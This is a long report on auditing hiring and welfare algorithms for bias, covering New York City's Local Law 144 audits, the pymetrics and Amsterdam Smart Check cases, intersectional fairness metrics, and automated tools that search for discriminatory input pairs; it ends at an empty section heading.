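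Random mistakes in assigning people to groups make a disparity look smaller. If two groups of equal size have selection rates of 40% and 60%, the ratio is 0.67. If the method puts 20% of each group in the other, the measured rates are 44% and 56%, and the ratio rises to 0.79. Other mistakes exaggerate the gap. If Black applicants from mostly white neighbourhoods are classified as white, and employers select them more often than other Black applicants, the measured rate for Black applicants will be too low. Errors are also more common when attributes are combined. A method that gets race right 80% of the time and sex right 95% of the time gets both right only about 76% of the time, if the errors are independent.

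The city's ban on imputed demographic data keeps these errors out of the published ratios but also leaves out large numbers of applicants. An imputed estimate, published separately and labelled, would give readers some idea of whether including those applicants would change the ratios.

### Pooled and test data

Audits must normally use historical data, which are records from real use of the tool and can be pooled from several employers. An employer can rely on a pooled audit if it contributed its own data or has never used the tool before. The employers in the pool need not have hired for similar jobs. Readers often cannot tell how much of the data, if any, came from the employer that posted the audit. Averaging across pooled data can also hide a low ratio in a single position, as Bommasani and colleagues found at pymetrics.

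Gerchick and colleagues found that different employers had posted audits with identical results, which they call silent duplicates. Audits of HireVue tools on the websites of JetBlue, Citizens, Pfizer and Burlington appeared to draw on the same analyses. The rules may well permit this, but an applicant to one of those companies learns little from its audit about how that company uses the tool.

If there is too little historical data for a "statistically significant" audit, the auditor can use test data. DCWP has not defined "statistically significant", and its only requirement for test data is an explanation of where they came from. About 16% of the audit reports used test data. In one, the auditor generated applicants' scores with a random-number function. In another, the test data produced the same selection rate for every group. Neither result can show how the tool treats real applicants.

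### What employers have published

In October and November 2023, 155 Cornell University students searched the websites of 391 employers for audit reports and the notices that employers must give applicants, spending up to half an hour on each employer. Wright and colleagues report that they and the students found 18 audit reports and 13 notices. Of the 267 employers with open jobs in New York City, 14 had posted an audit.

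The other employers did not necessarily break the law. Employers decide for themselves whether the law covers their tools, so an outsider who finds no audit cannot tell whether one was required. Wright and colleagues call this "null compliance". An employer might use no such tool, might have concluded that its tool is not covered, or might be withholding a bad result. Of 26 employers that answered a follow-up email, 23 said the law did not apply to them, and one said it had stopped using these tools for jobs in the city. The sample leaned towards companies that hire Cornell graduates, so practice in lower-paid work could be different.

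Only 9 of the 386 impact ratios in these reports were below 0.8. Wright and colleagues suspect that employers publish good results and withhold others. In interviews for a companion study, auditors said that many tools on the market, and perhaps most, fall below the four-fifths threshold, and that some clients had paid for audits but not posted them. One employer took down a report with ratios below 0.8 before the student search began, for reasons unknown outside the company. These findings are consistent with selective publication but do not prove it.

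Low ratios were much more common in the larger collection that Gerchick and colleagues assembled, which covers 116 audits in 44 reports published up to early November 2024. In 53% of the audits, at least one ratio was below 0.8. Part of the difference arises because the 53% is a share of audits, whereas the earlier 2.3% is a share of ratios. If each audit contains 20 ratios and each ratio has a 2.3% chance of being low, more than a third of audits will contain at least one low ratio. All the low ratios in the larger collection came from comparisons by race or by race and sex combined, so audits by sex alone would have found none.

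More than half of the audits also contained an impact ratio above 1, which the city's definition rules out, usually because auditors disagreed about which groups could serve as the most-selected one. For 86% of the audits, Gerchick and colleagues could not find the date the employer first used the tool, although the law requires it.

### The Comptroller's audit of enforcement

The New York State Comptroller examined the DCWP's enforcement of the law from July 2023 to June 2025 and in December 2025 called it "ineffective". According to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), 75% of the auditors' test calls to the city's 311 line about hiring tools never reached the DCWP. Timko and Schmidt report in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that one test caller was told to take the complaint to the employer.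 They write for DCI Consulting, which conducts Local Law 144 audits.

The DCWP reviewed the published audits of 32 companies and identified one problem. The Comptroller's staff later reviewed the same companies and identified at least 17 potential violations, involving the auditors' independence, the data and methods, and the public posting. Their review covered only employers that had published something, so it could not show how many others should have.

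The DCWP replied that it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance, but it would have little evidence either way, because it waits for complaints and its complaint line misdirects most callers. The agency accepted 10 of the 13 recommendations in full and one in part, and promised better handling of complaints and closer review of audits. It declined to look for violators proactively or to study why it receives so few complaints. Timko and Schmidt say the law allows proactive enforcement, so the limit comes from the agency's resources and choices.

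### Do the ratios detect intersectional discrimination?

Even a complete and honest table leaves open what kind of disparity it has found. Legal scholars distinguish between additive discrimination, in which a person suffers from sexism and racism side by side, and intersectional discrimination, in which the two are inseparable and produce a disadvantage that neither would produce alone. Wolters, in *Beyond Silos*, takes this distinction from the legal scholar Sandra Fredman. The same impact ratio can come from either:

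| | Additive | Only in the combination |
|---|---|---|
| White men | 60% | 40% |
| White women | 50% | 60% |
| Black men | 50% | 60% |
| Black women | 40% | 40% |
| Impact ratio for women | 0.82 | 1.00 |
| Impact ratio for Black applicants | 0.82 | 1.00 |
| Impact ratio for Black women | 0.67 | 0.67 |

In the first column, being a woman lowers an applicant's selection rate by 10 percentage points regardless of race, and being Black lowers it by 10 points regardless of sex. Black women face both reductions, 20 points in total. The second column has the same pattern as the 400 applicants in the first section, where neither race nor sex affects the rate on average. Black women have a ratio of 0.67 in both columns, so an auditor who looks only at that ratio cannot distinguish the two patterns.

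Statisticians distinguish them with an interaction term, which is the sex gap among Black applicants minus the sex gap among white applicants. In the first column this is (40 − 50) − (50 − 60) = 0. In the second it is (40 − 60) − (60 − 40) = −40 points. An auditor could compute the interaction from the published table, but the rules do not require it. With four cells of equal size, the interaction's standard error is about twice that of the overall gap between women and men, so detecting an interaction takes about four times as many applicants as detecting an overall sex gap of the same size.

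Kanubala and Valera (2025), in *On the Misalignment Between Legal Notions and Statistical Metrics of Intersectional Fairness*, tested existing intersectional metrics on artificial data in which they controlled the amount of each kind of discrimination. The metrics responded more strongly to additive or compounded bias than to true interactions, and often failed to detect discrimination that existed only in the combination of attributes. Kanubala and Valera conclude that these metrics measure disparity across several attributes at once, and that a metric should be called intersectional only if it is explicitly designed for interactions.

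This complaint about the name is fair, and it matters when someone has to explain or repair a disparity. Correcting a tool's treatment of women and of Black applicants separately would fix the disparity in the first column but not the one in the second. The complaint is a weaker reason to stop computing the ratios. In her original article, Crenshaw counted the combined effect of race and sex discrimination among the harms that Black women suffer, alongside discrimination against them specifically as Black women. Tests of single attributes can also miss the additive case, because both ratios of 0.82 pass the four-fifths rule and only the combined row fails it.

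Courts have had trouble with discrimination that arises only from a combination of grounds. *DeGraffenreid* is the American example, and *Parris v Trinity College Dublin* (2016) is a close European parallel. In *Parris*, a pension scheme refused a survivor's pension to a same-sex partner because the couple had registered their partnership after the member turned 60, although the law had not let them do so earlier. The EU's Court of Justice found no discrimination by age or by sexual orientation, and held that combining the two grounds could not create discrimination if neither established it alone. Wolters finds that EU law generally still treats each ground separately, although the European Parliament called for change in 2022. A 2023 directive on equal pay, however, recognises combinations of sex with other grounds.

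### Other rules on testing outcomes

The EU's AI Act will require providers of high-risk systems, including hiring tools, to check their training and test data for biases likely to lead to unlawful discrimination, and to take steps against them. Article 10 does not set a ratio or threshold, or require a table of combined groups. These duties were postponed this year and will apply to hiring tools from December 2, 2027.

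In 2024 Colorado passed a broader law than New York City's. In its original form, it required developers and users of high-risk systems to take reasonable care to prevent algorithmic discrimination, including unlawful differences in impact as well as in treatment, but it did not require them to publish ratios. In 2025 lawmakers delayed its start from February 1 to June 30, 2026, to give themselves time to revise it. The president singled out the Colorado law in a December 2025 order on state AI laws, arguing that it might force models to give false answers to avoid unequal results.

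Federal policy had already turned against outcome tests. On April 23, 2025, President Trump signed Executive Order 14281, directing agencies to give low priority to enforcing disparate-impact liability, the rule that an employer can be liable for adverse impact it did not intend. The Justice Department's opinion against the Uniform Guidelines and the EEOC's plan to rescind parts of them followed in 2026. But workers can still sue over disparate impact because Congress wrote it into Title VII in 1991, and New York City's human rights law also allows such claims.

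The order's main argument is that liability for unequal outcomes pushes employers to balance their hiring by race, which is itself discrimination. This can happen, as when New Haven, Connecticut, threw out a firefighters' promotion exam because white candidates had done better on it. In *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009), the Supreme Court ruled that the city had discriminated against those who had passed. People who design employment tests raise a second objection. Joseph D. Abraham, an executive in that industry, argued in DCWP's *Public Comments Proposed Rules Related to Automated Employment Decision Tools* that nobody can judge bias from an impact ratio without asking whether the scores are valid, meaning that they measure what the job requires. An accurate tool can produce a low ratio when groups have different base rates.

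The argument for outcome tests goes back to *Griggs v. Duke Power* (1971). The company required a high-school diploma and passing test scores for jobs that employees without them were already doing well. These requirements excluded Black workers at a much higher rate, and the company had not shown that they were related to the work, so the Supreme Court held them unlawful without proof of intent to discriminate. The argument is stronger for software, because a model has no intent to prove and can disadvantage a group using data that doesn't mention race or sex.

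A hiring requirement can be valid even if it produces a low ratio, so the ratio alone doesn't prove discrimination, and *Griggs* already allows for this. The ratio is still worth calculating, because nobody will check the validity of a requirement whose effects nobody has measured. The fear of racial balancing concerns what employers do after a low result, and Local Law 144 does not require them to do anything. The federal retreat could even make audits easier to publish, if Wright and colleagues are right that employers withhold low ratios partly for fear of the EEOC, but it also gives those employers less reason to fix the tools.

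## pymetrics and Amsterdam: tests before use compared with results in use

A developer can test a system on data gathered beforehand, or examine its decisions about real people once it is in use. The results can differ because real applicants may not resemble the people in the test data. Outsiders have examined both stages for the hiring models of the vendor pymetrics and for a model that Amsterdam built to screen welfare applications.

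pymetrics asks job applicants to play online games that it says measure traits such as processing speed, altruism and willingness to take risks. To build a model for a client, it has at least 50 current employees in the role play the games, and the model learns to distinguish them from other players in the company's database. It then recommends applicants who play like the employees. The model never sees anyone's race or sex, but it can still favour a group whose members happen to play like the current staff.

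### The audit of the code

In the summer of 2020, four computer scientists at Northeastern University examined how pymetrics guarded against this. *Building and Auditing Fair Algorithms* (Wilson, Ghosh and colleagues, 2021) reports the results. pymetrics paid for the audit in full, through a grant to the university, before it saw the findings. The auditors could publish unfavourable results after giving the company 30 days to fix any problems. Four of the paper's eight authors worked for pymetrics, though according to the paper they did not materially write or alter the audit's methods or results.

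The auditors received the blank template that pymetrics used to build models, the completed code for seven client projects, and the full data for one of those projects. They also watched an employee build and deploy a model, to confirm that the company used this code.

Before releasing a model, pymetrics ran it on a "bias group", typically more than 10,000 earlier players who had stated their sex and race, with equal numbers from each group. The model had to pass the four-fifths rule with cutoffs at the 50th and 70th percentiles of the scores. The auditors confirmed that the code applied the rule correctly to seven groups: men, women, and white, Black, Hispanic, Asian and multiracial people. They then tried to get a biased model approved by feeding the code manipulated data about a client's employees, but failed. The software allowed data scientists to upload untested models, but a colleague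 had to review each model against a checklist of more than 100 questions.

The auditors had agreed beforehand not to evaluate intersectional groups, because by their account the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission did not treat such groups as protected. pymetrics had expressed interest in the question. According to the paper, the company could face a legal dispute if it chose a less accurate model to meet a standard that regulators had not set. That risk is a stronger reason for caution about changing a model than for not measuring how Black women fare under it.

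The audit also did not cover models in use. pymetrics said that it retested its models on real applicants and replaced any that failed. The company's guide, which Wilson, Mislove and colleagues quote in *Auditing the pymetrics Model Generation Process*, called for a separate test of each position at each location. It also excluded any group that made up less than 2% of the data for a position. This rule could easily leave Black applicants out of some tests, because they were only 3.6% of all applicants in the company's later records.

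### Results for all jobs together and for each job

Researchers at pymetrics published an analysis of the company's models in use across 60 jobs at 26 employers. They reported average impact ratios of 0.93 for Black applicants relative to white ones, 0.97 for Hispanic applicants and 0.98 for women relative to men. Bommasani and colleagues object that the company reported only aggregate results, whereas the US guidelines on employee selection apply to each job.

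They obtained the company's records for about 4.2 million applications to 1,746 positions at 156 employers, from December 2018 to December 2022. pymetrics could ask them to remove confidential information but could not veto publication. With all positions pooled, the models recommended 58.3% of white applicants, 56.8% of Hispanic applicants, 53.3% of Asian applicants and 52.5% of Black applicants. The ratio of the Black rate to the white rate was 0.90, consistent with the company's conclusion.

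Bommasani and colleagues then tested each position where at least 30 applicants had stated their race. They counted adverse impact only if a group's ratio was below 0.8 and the gap was still significant after a false-discovery correction.

| | Positions tested | Positions with adverse impact | Share of the group's applications sent to those positions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black applicants | 772 | 82 (10.6%) | 25.9% |
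| Asian applicants | 883 | 47 (5.3%) | 14.7% |
| Hispanic applicants | 748 | 6 (0.8%) | 1.6% |
| White applicants | 877 | 4 (0.5%) | 0.8% |

The correction reduces the number of positions showing adverse impact on Black applicants from 136 to 82. Those 82 attracted about 490 applications each from Black applicants, compared with fewer than 170 for the other positions tested. A gap is easier to detect where more people apply, which partly explains why these 82, a tenth of the positions, account for a quarter of the applications.

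Pooling jobs can hide such results, just as averaging over race or sex can, because opposite disparities cancel out. Suppose a bank and a retailer each have 200 Black and 200 white applicants. The bank's model recommends 90 of the Black applicants and 120 of the white ones, so the ratio for Black applicants is 0.75. The retailer's model recommends 120 Black applicants and 90 white ones, so the ratio for white applicants is 0.75. Together the two models recommend 210 of the 400 applicants in each group, so the pooled ratio is 1.0 even though both models fail the four-fifths rule.

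Disparities that all run in the same direction can disappear too, if the groups tend to apply for different jobs:

| | Black applicants | White applicants | Impact ratio for Black applicants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warehouse job | 240 of 400 (60%) | 80 of 100 (80%) | 0.75 |
| Analyst job | 30 of 100 (30%) | 160 of 400 (40%) | 0.75 |
| Both jobs | 270 of 500 (54%) | 240 of 500 (48%) | 1.00 |

Black applicants have a lower acceptance rate for each job but a higher one overall, because most of them applied for the warehouse job, which accepts a larger share of its applicants. Statisticians call this Simpson's paradox.

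The pymetrics records contain signs of such offsetting. In the 82 positions, the models would have recommended 11,513 more Black applicants if they had selected them at the same rate as the most-selected racial group. That is an average gap of 29 percentage points. Spread over all applications from Black applicants, this shortfall comes to about 7.5 points, more than the pooled gap of 5.8 points between Black and white applicants. Something elsewhere in the pool must have offset part of it, such as the mix of jobs, smaller gaps in the opposite direction, or positions where the most-selected group was not white.

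Grouping jobs by occupation also hid most of the disparities. The average ratio fell below 0.8 only in architecture and engineering, where it was 0.65 for Black applicants and 0.79 for Asian applicants, across no more than ten positions each. Bommasani and colleagues recommend that auditors test each position separately, and note that the guidance for New York City's hiring-audit law does not include this step.

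### Why models that passed could fail later

If every model passed the four-fifths rule before release, as pymetrics said, some must have produced different results for real applicants than for the bias group. This is plausible even if the code worked perfectly, because the company drew its bias group from people who had applied for many jobs in many countries, whereas each position attracts its own kind of applicant.

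Suppose a model favours risk-taking. If Black and white players in the database take risks equally often, the model will pass the fairness test. But if a trading firm then recruits through a network of mostly white former traders, its white applicants may take more risks than its Black applicants, in which case the model will recommend a larger share of the white applicants.

Wilson and colleagues were concerned that the bias group might not represent future applicants, but considered retesting in use a reasonable safeguard. The later records are not enough to judge how well that safeguard worked, because they cover four years and pymetrics may have withdrawn the models for some of the 82 positions after finding a problem. Some clients also asked for customised fairness tests, which the auditors did not assess.

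### Race and sex together

An appendix to Bommasani and colleagues' paper gives the intersectional results that the Northeastern auditors had agreed to leave out. Each percentage in the middle column is a share of the positions tested for that group.

| | Pooled selection rate | Positions with adverse impact | Share of the group's applications sent to those positions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black women | 53.0% | 56 (8.5%) | 43.8% |
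| Black men | 52.0% | 71 (9.7%) | 35.4% |
| Asian women | 51.9% | 57 (6.7%) | 19.6% |
| Asian men | 54.1% | 45 (5.2%) | 19.5% |
| White women | 58.2% | 3 (0.4%) | 0.7% |
| White men | 58.3% | 4 (0.5%) | 0.9% |

A test by sex alone would have found adverse impact on women in only 17 positions and on men in only one. Bommasani and colleagues conclude that the intersectional disparities resemble those for each racial group, regardless of the applicant's sex.

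The last column does not necessarily contradict this. It shows that 43.8% of Black women's applications went to positions with adverse impact on Black women, compared with 25.9% for Black applicants as a whole, but the two figures use different benchmarks. The test compares each group's selection rate with that of the most-selected group, and the highest rate will usually be higher when there are more groups. Black women can therefore fall below the 0.8 line in a position where Black applicants as a whole do not, even if the model treats Black women and Black men alike.

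In the pooled rates, too, the combination of race and sex made little difference on average. Black women did one percentage point better than Black men, and white women and white men did about equally well. The gap was slightly larger between Asian women and Asian men, with the women doing about two points worse. These averages could hide opposite patterns in individual positions, just as the averages by race did.

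### What the records leave out

Race is missing for about 60% of the applicants, so Bommasani and colleagues expect that they have undercounted adverse impact. They could not test positions where too few people stated their race, and they missed affected applicants who did not state theirs. They have probably undercounted the affected people and positions, but complete data could raise or lower the ratios, as in the New York audits. Many of the applicants also live outside the United States, where American racial categories and employment law may not fit.

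The records also do not show which applicants would have done the job well, so a defender of pymetrics could object that unequal selection rates do not prove unequal treatment of equally good applicants.

Bommasani and colleagues concede that they cannot measure the applicants' quality or the models' validity, but say that adverse impact can be enough to start an investigation under US law, even without evidence about quality. They do not claim that the employers broke the law, and they cannot tell whether a less discriminatory model would have served the employers as well.

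pymetrics adopted the four-fifths rule as its standard and told clients that its models met it. A selection-rate ratio below 0.8 in use conflicts with that assurance, regardless of which applicants were better qualified. Whether the disparities were justified depends on how well the games predict job performance. pymetrics showed the Northeastern auditors confidential studies of this, and the auditors urged the company to publish them.

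Testing each position separately can also miss the harm to applicants who are rejected by one employer after another. Among people who applied to four positions that used pymetrics, 10% were not recommended for any of them. If the decisions had been independent, each with the average rejection rate of 41.8%, about 3% would have been rejected for all four. Applicants could play the games only once every 330 days, so different employers' models scored them on largely the same results.

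### Amsterdam's welfare model

Amsterdam tested its Smart Check model on real welfare applications before it could affect anyone. The city began designing the model in 2019 to decide which applications to investigate. Investigators can demand bank statements, summon applicants to meetings and visit their homes. More than half of these investigations find nothing wrong. The city hoped to investigate fewer people and find more errors with a model that was less biased than its caseworkers.

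Lighthouse Reports, MIT Technology Review and the Dutch newspaper Trouw jointly investigated the project. The Pulitzer Center republished the main article, *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025). The model used 15 characteristics, such as an applicant's assets, earlier benefits and number of registered addresses. It did not use sex, nationality or age. The city trained it on about 3,400 past investigations, so it could learn any prejudice that had influenced those cases.

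The city gave the journalists its code and several versions of the model, but data protection law barred it from sharing records about individuals. Lighthouse Reports explains in *The Limits of Ethical AI* that the journalists therefore wrote tests, city staff ran them on the real data, and the city returned the totals. Outsiders could run group tests on many other public systems this way. They would have to trust the agency, though, and here the city could not exactly reproduce some of its own earlier results.

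The totals covered sex, age, Dutch citizenship, Western or non-Western nationality, and parenthood, each on its own. Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* gives four measures for the original model:

| | Dutch applicants | Non-Dutch applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged, among all applicants | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| Wrongly flagged, among all applicants (false positive share) | 13.7% | 17.7% |
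| Flagged, among applicants with nothing to investigate (false positive rate) | 25.9% | 43.9% |
| Wrongly flagged, among those flagged (false discovery rate) | 39.6% | 33.3% |

Non-Dutch applicants fare worse on the first three measures, and Dutch applicants fare worse on the fourth. The figures imply that 47% of the Dutch applications and 60% of the non-Dutch ones counted as worth investigating. The measures conflict because these base rates differ.

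The city chose the false positive share because it wanted to spread the burden of needless investigations evenly. This measure is also easier to calculate, since the city only has to check the applications that the model flags. For the false positive rate, it would also need to know which unflagged applications were in order.

But equal false positive shares would not protect honest applicants in both groups equally. If the model wrongly flagged 15% of all applicants in each group, it would flag 28% of the Dutch applicants with nothing to investigate and 37% of the non-Dutch ones, because a smaller share of the non-Dutch group has nothing to investigate. The city also admitted that staff used subjective judgement to label applications as worth investigating, so some of the difference in base rates may reflect bias.

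### The clients' council

At the end of 2021, the city presented its plans to the Participation Council, an advisory body of up to 15 benefit recipients and representatives of interest groups. In March 2022 the council asked the city to stop. According to the city's research platform, openresearch.amsterdam, the council argued that treating characteristics such as age as signs of fraud was discriminatory, that the city would be processing a great deal of personal data to find a small number of irregularities, and that the project lacked transparency and democratic control. The council put the share of fraudulent applications at about 3%.

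The city removed age and some other variables but continued with the project. Removing them answered only part of the first objection, because the remaining characteristics could still act as proxies. The second and third objections would apply even to a model with equal error rates.

### Reweighting the data

For the first trial, the city ran the model on applications from April 2021 to March 2022. Experts then re-examined the flagged applications, with no consequences for the applicants. Measured by false positive share, the model was 30% more likely to wrongly flag a non-Dutch applicant than a Dutch one, and almost twice as likely to wrongly flag someone of non-Western nationality as someone of Western nationality. It was also 14% more likely to wrongly flag a man than a woman.

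The city ran the same test on its caseworkers, which few organisations do. The caseworkers had the opposite tendency, wrongly flagging women and Dutch nationals more often.

The city reweighted the training data to correct the model. Suppose the data show that staff considered 60 of 100 non-Western applicants and 40 of 100 Western applicants worth investigating. Reweighting can count each of the 60 non-Western applicants as 0.83 of a case and each of the other 40 as 1.25 cases, which gives that group 50 cases of each kind. Doing the reverse for Western applicants gives them the same balance, so the model is less likely to treat characteristics common among non-Western applicants as warning signs.

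In a repeat of the test, the false positive shares of Western and non-Western applicants were almost equal. The city wrote in its *Researchworthiness* entry in the national Algorithm Register that the model treated groups more equally than existing practice did on almost all sensitive characteristics. However, the reweighting did not reduce the bias against men, and the gap in false discovery rates by nationality grew. The gap between parents and other applicants, which the city had not examined, also grew.

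Lighthouse Reports slightly overstates the case when it calls such trade-offs between measures mathematically guaranteed. Different base rates rule out full equality on every measure, but a more accurate model can sometimes narrow several gaps at once. Making a model fairer by nationality also doesn't necessarily make it less fair to parents.

Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised the city, objected that reweighting by nationality could leave bias against migrant women. If the city corrected that, the model might still be unfair to migrant women in particular postal codes. The published totals cannot show whether such bias remained, because none is broken down by two attributes at once. The later pilot covered nearly 1,600 applications, or about 400 for each combination of sex and migration background if the groups were equal. With groups that small, a test would have less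 than a 50% chance of detecting a difference between false positive shares of 15% and 20%.

### The live pilot

When the pilot began in spring 2023, the model's results began to affect real applicants. According to Lighthouse Reports, the bias reappeared in the opposite direction. The model was 22% more likely to wrongly flag a woman than a man, and it wrongly flagged Dutch applicants more often than non-Dutch ones. It also flagged more people than caseworkers had, and was little better at finding applications that deserved investigation.

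The model probably flagged too many applicants because more than half of its training cases counted as worth investigating, while caseworkers flagged only about 7% of real applicants. A model trained on such data tends to give scores that are too high, and the city could have compensated by raising the threshold.

The reversal is harder to explain. Reweighting may have overcorrected, the applicants may have changed, or staff may have judged the flagged cases differently once the decisions were real. Some of it could also be chance. If the model wrongly flagged 15% of 800 men and 18.3% of 800 women, a relative difference of 22%, chance alone would produce a gap that large about 8% of the time. If both rates were twice as high, the relative difference would be the same, but chance would produce the gap less than 1% of the time. The relative difference is therefore not enough to tell whether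 the gap is due to chance.

The city gives a more favourable account on openresearch.amsterdam. It reports that the model appeared to perform better than the old method and reduced false positives, and that the bias analysis was inconclusive. The inconclusive result is consistent with the uncertainty in a pilot of this size. The performance claim conflicts with the journalists' findings, and there is no side-by-side comparison to resolve the disagreement because, according to Lighthouse Reports, the model fully replaced the old process during the pilot.

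Hilde Weerts, quoted in Cursor's *Fairness methods alone won't fix algorithmic discrimination*, says that "you can only really determine discrimination once it has already occurred." Amsterdam's first trial is a partial counterexample, since it revealed a large bias without affecting any applicant. The trial used real applications, which should make it a more realistic test than pymetrics's bias group, but it did not predict how the corrected model would behave a year later.

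### The decision to stop

In early November 2023, de Zwart advised the city to abandon Smart Check, arguing that it carried an unavoidable risk of automating unequal treatment and that the city had not shown enough benefit to justify this. Later that month Rutger Groot Wassink, the alderman for social affairs, ended the pilot. The city could not rule out that the model discriminated, and he said he would have found it very difficult to justify continuing. The project manager had wanted about another year to test and improve the model. The city council later agreed with the decision. The city estimated the cost at about €500,000, plus €35,000 for advice from the consulting firm Deloitte.

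The decision returned the work to caseworkers, whom the city's own analysis had found to be biased against women and Dutch nationals. Loek Berkers, a data scientist who had worked on the model, told the journalists that many of de Zwart's concerns about layered biases also applied to the caseworkers. This is a fair criticism of a standard that requires certainty only from software, but it doesn't justify keeping the model, which had not clearly outperformed the caseworkers on either accuracy or fairness. The city promised a report on caseworker bias but had postponed it several times by June 2025.

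## Automated search for pairs of people a model treats differently

The audits of pymetrics and Amsterdam's welfare model measured how real applicants fared, but software testers often use invented ones. A program generates many applicants, gives the model two or more versions of each with different protected attributes, and records every case in which the decision changes. This is an automated paired test, and each case it finds is an adversarial fairness probe.

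### The definition of a discriminatory pair

Let *p* be an applicant's protected attributes, *n* everything else the model receives, and *D* the model's decision. Two valid inputs (*p*, *n*) and (*p′*, *n*) form a discriminatory pair if

*p* ≠ *p′* and *D*(*p*, *n*) ≠ *D*(*p′*, *n*)

*Concolic Testing on Individual Fairness of Neural Network Models* (Huang, Hong and Yu, 2025) uses this definition, under which the two people must differ in at least one protected attribute and may differ in several. The definition therefore covers intersectional groups without modification. With two sexes, five racial categories and four age bands, each applicant has 39 counterparts, and changing one attribute at a time would test only eight of them.

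Researchers call the absence of such pairs individual fairness. This standard is strict because a single pair among all possible applicants violates it.

### From random sampling to guided search

The earliest of these tools was Themis, which Sainyam Galhotra, Yuriy Brun and Alexandra Meliou described in *Fairness Testing* (2017). Themis generates applicants with random attributes and checks whether changing the protected attributes changes the software's output. It uses the share of applicants whose output changes to estimate how often the software discriminates. Galhotra and his colleagues found that discrimination was common, even in software whose developers had explicitly aimed for fairness.

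Random sampling is slow when pairs are rare, so Sakshi Udeshi, Pryanshu Arora and Sudipta Chattopadhyay introduced Aequitas in 2018. As *Fairway* (2020) describes it, Aequitas first samples at random, then generates more discriminatory inputs by making small changes to every one it has found. This works because models usually treat similar people similarly, so small changes to one discriminatory pair often produce another. According to *Machine Learning Testing* (2019), a survey of the field, Aequitas also retrains the model to reduce the discrimination it finds.

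Aequitas has random, semi-directed and fully directed versions of its search, according to *How fair are we?* (2024). Favouring changes that worked before narrows the search. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *MAFT*, found that Aequitas keeps returning to the same parts of the input space and so misses most of the pairs that later tools find.

### How ADF uses gradients

ADF (2020) searches for people whose outcome would change if only a protected attribute were different. It uses the neural network's gradient, which shows how much the output would change if each input changed slightly. The technique comes from attacks on image classifiers, which use the gradient to find the smallest change that will make a classifier mislabel a picture.

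Suppose a lender's model approves anyone who scores at least 50, and calculates the score as

5 × monthly income in thousands of dollars + 3 × years in current job + 0.5 × years with the bank + 4 if the applicant is a man

The search begins with a woman who earns $9,000 a month and has been in her job and with the bank for six years. The steps below follow Wang and colleagues' description of EIDIG, a faster successor to ADF.

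| | Income | Years in job | Years with bank | Woman's score | Man's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 9 | 6 | 6 | 66 (approve) | 70 (approve) |
| After one step | 8 | 5 | 5 | 57.5 (approve) | 61.5 (approve) |
| After two steps | 7 | 4 | 4 | 49 (reject) | 53 (approve) |

In the global phase, the program sorts the training data into clusters of similar people and takes starting applicants from each cluster in turn, so the search covers different kinds of people. For each applicant, it creates every counterpart and picks the one whose output differs most from the applicant's. In this example, the only counterpart is a man with the same record. The model approves both, so the program computes the gradient for each and moves both one step in the direction that makes the model less confident of its decision. The two applicants remain identical except for sex. After two steps, they are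 so close to the threshold that the four points for being a man put them on opposite sides of it.

The local phase looks for more pairs near this one. It now changes one attribute at a time and favours those that have little effect on the score, because a large change in score would put both applicants on the same side of the threshold again. The chance of picking an attribute is inversely proportional to its gradient, so the program picks years with the bank 79% of the time, years in the job 13% and income 8%. Any whole number of years with the bank from zero to five gives a discriminatory pair, so the search can turn one pair into six. Adding or subtracting $1,000 of income would give both applicants the same decision.

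A real network's gradients vary from one applicant to the next, so the program has to recalculate them as it searches.

*Automatic Fairness Testing of Neural Classifiers through Adversarial Sampling* (2021), an extended account of ADF, compares it with symbolic generation, an earlier method combining a logical solver with simplified explanations of the model's decisions. ADF's success rate was on average 324% higher in the global phase and 32% higher in the local phase. The smaller gain in the local phase makes sense, since many small changes will work close to a known pair and guidance helps less there.

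Developers can also use the pairs to repair the model. They relabel a sample by majority vote, add it to the training data and retrain. Huang and colleagues measured the effect on one model by changing the race, age or sex of people sampled from the dataset. The model's decision changed for 9.33% of them before retraining, 2.61% after retraining with ADF's pairs and about 1% after retraining with EIDIG's. Every retrained model still treated the two people in some pairs differently.

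### Searching without gradients, and proving that no pair exists

A tester can compute gradients directly only with access to the inside of the model, which vendors seldom give. MAFT estimates them from outside. It raises one input by a small amount *h*, observes the change in the model's output *f*, and divides:

gradient for attribute *i* ≈ [*f*(*x* with attribute *i* raised by *h*) − *f*(*x*)] ÷ *h*

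In the loan example, raising income from 7 to 8 raises the score by 5, which is exactly the weight on income. The estimate is rougher for a neural network, but the search mostly needs the right direction to move in.

Wang and colleagues tested MAFT on seven datasets, including credit, census and medical records. MAFT found almost 15 times as many discriminatory inputs as Aequitas, though it generated them 28% more slowly. It found about as many as ADF and EIDIG, both of which need access to the model's internals. Each test covered a single protected attribute, so the results do not show how well MAFT finds intersectional pairs. MAFT needs the model's confidence, such as a 62% probability of repayment, so it would not work on a service that returns only "approve" or "reject".

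None of these searches can show that a model has no discriminatory pairs, but PyFair, a tool that Huang and colleagues built, sometimes can. It uses the fact that many networks consist of units that output zero when their input is negative and otherwise pass it on unchanged. Once the on and off units are known, the network reduces to a linear formula that a solver can analyse exactly. Each pattern of on and off units is a path through the network.

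PyFair joins two copies of the network that receive the same *n* but different values of *p*, and adds an output that equals 1 if their decisions differ. It runs one concrete input through the joined network and records the conditions that determine its path. It then reverses one of these conditions and uses the solver to find an input that takes the new path. If PyFair covers every possible path and the extra output never equals 1, the model has no discriminatory pairs.

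Proving a model fair is difficult because the number of paths to check can double with each added unit. A network with 20 units can have about a million paths, and one with 100 units can have far more than any computer could check. Huang and colleagues tested the proof procedure on five small models that they had made fair by setting every weight on age to zero. PyFair proved two of them fair within its 30-minute limit, one after 40 seconds and the other two seconds before the limit. A person could have seen from the zero weights that age had no effect, so proving a large commercial model fair in this way still seems far from practical.

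PyFair is more useful for finding pairs. It found them in 15 of 17 networks when several protected attributes could change at once. A simpler version of the search found pairs in four bank-marketing models for which random sampling had measured a discrimination rate of zero. On a credit model, the simpler version found no pairs from 1,500 starting points, although another tool, Fairify, had found one.

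### Changing several attributes in a text

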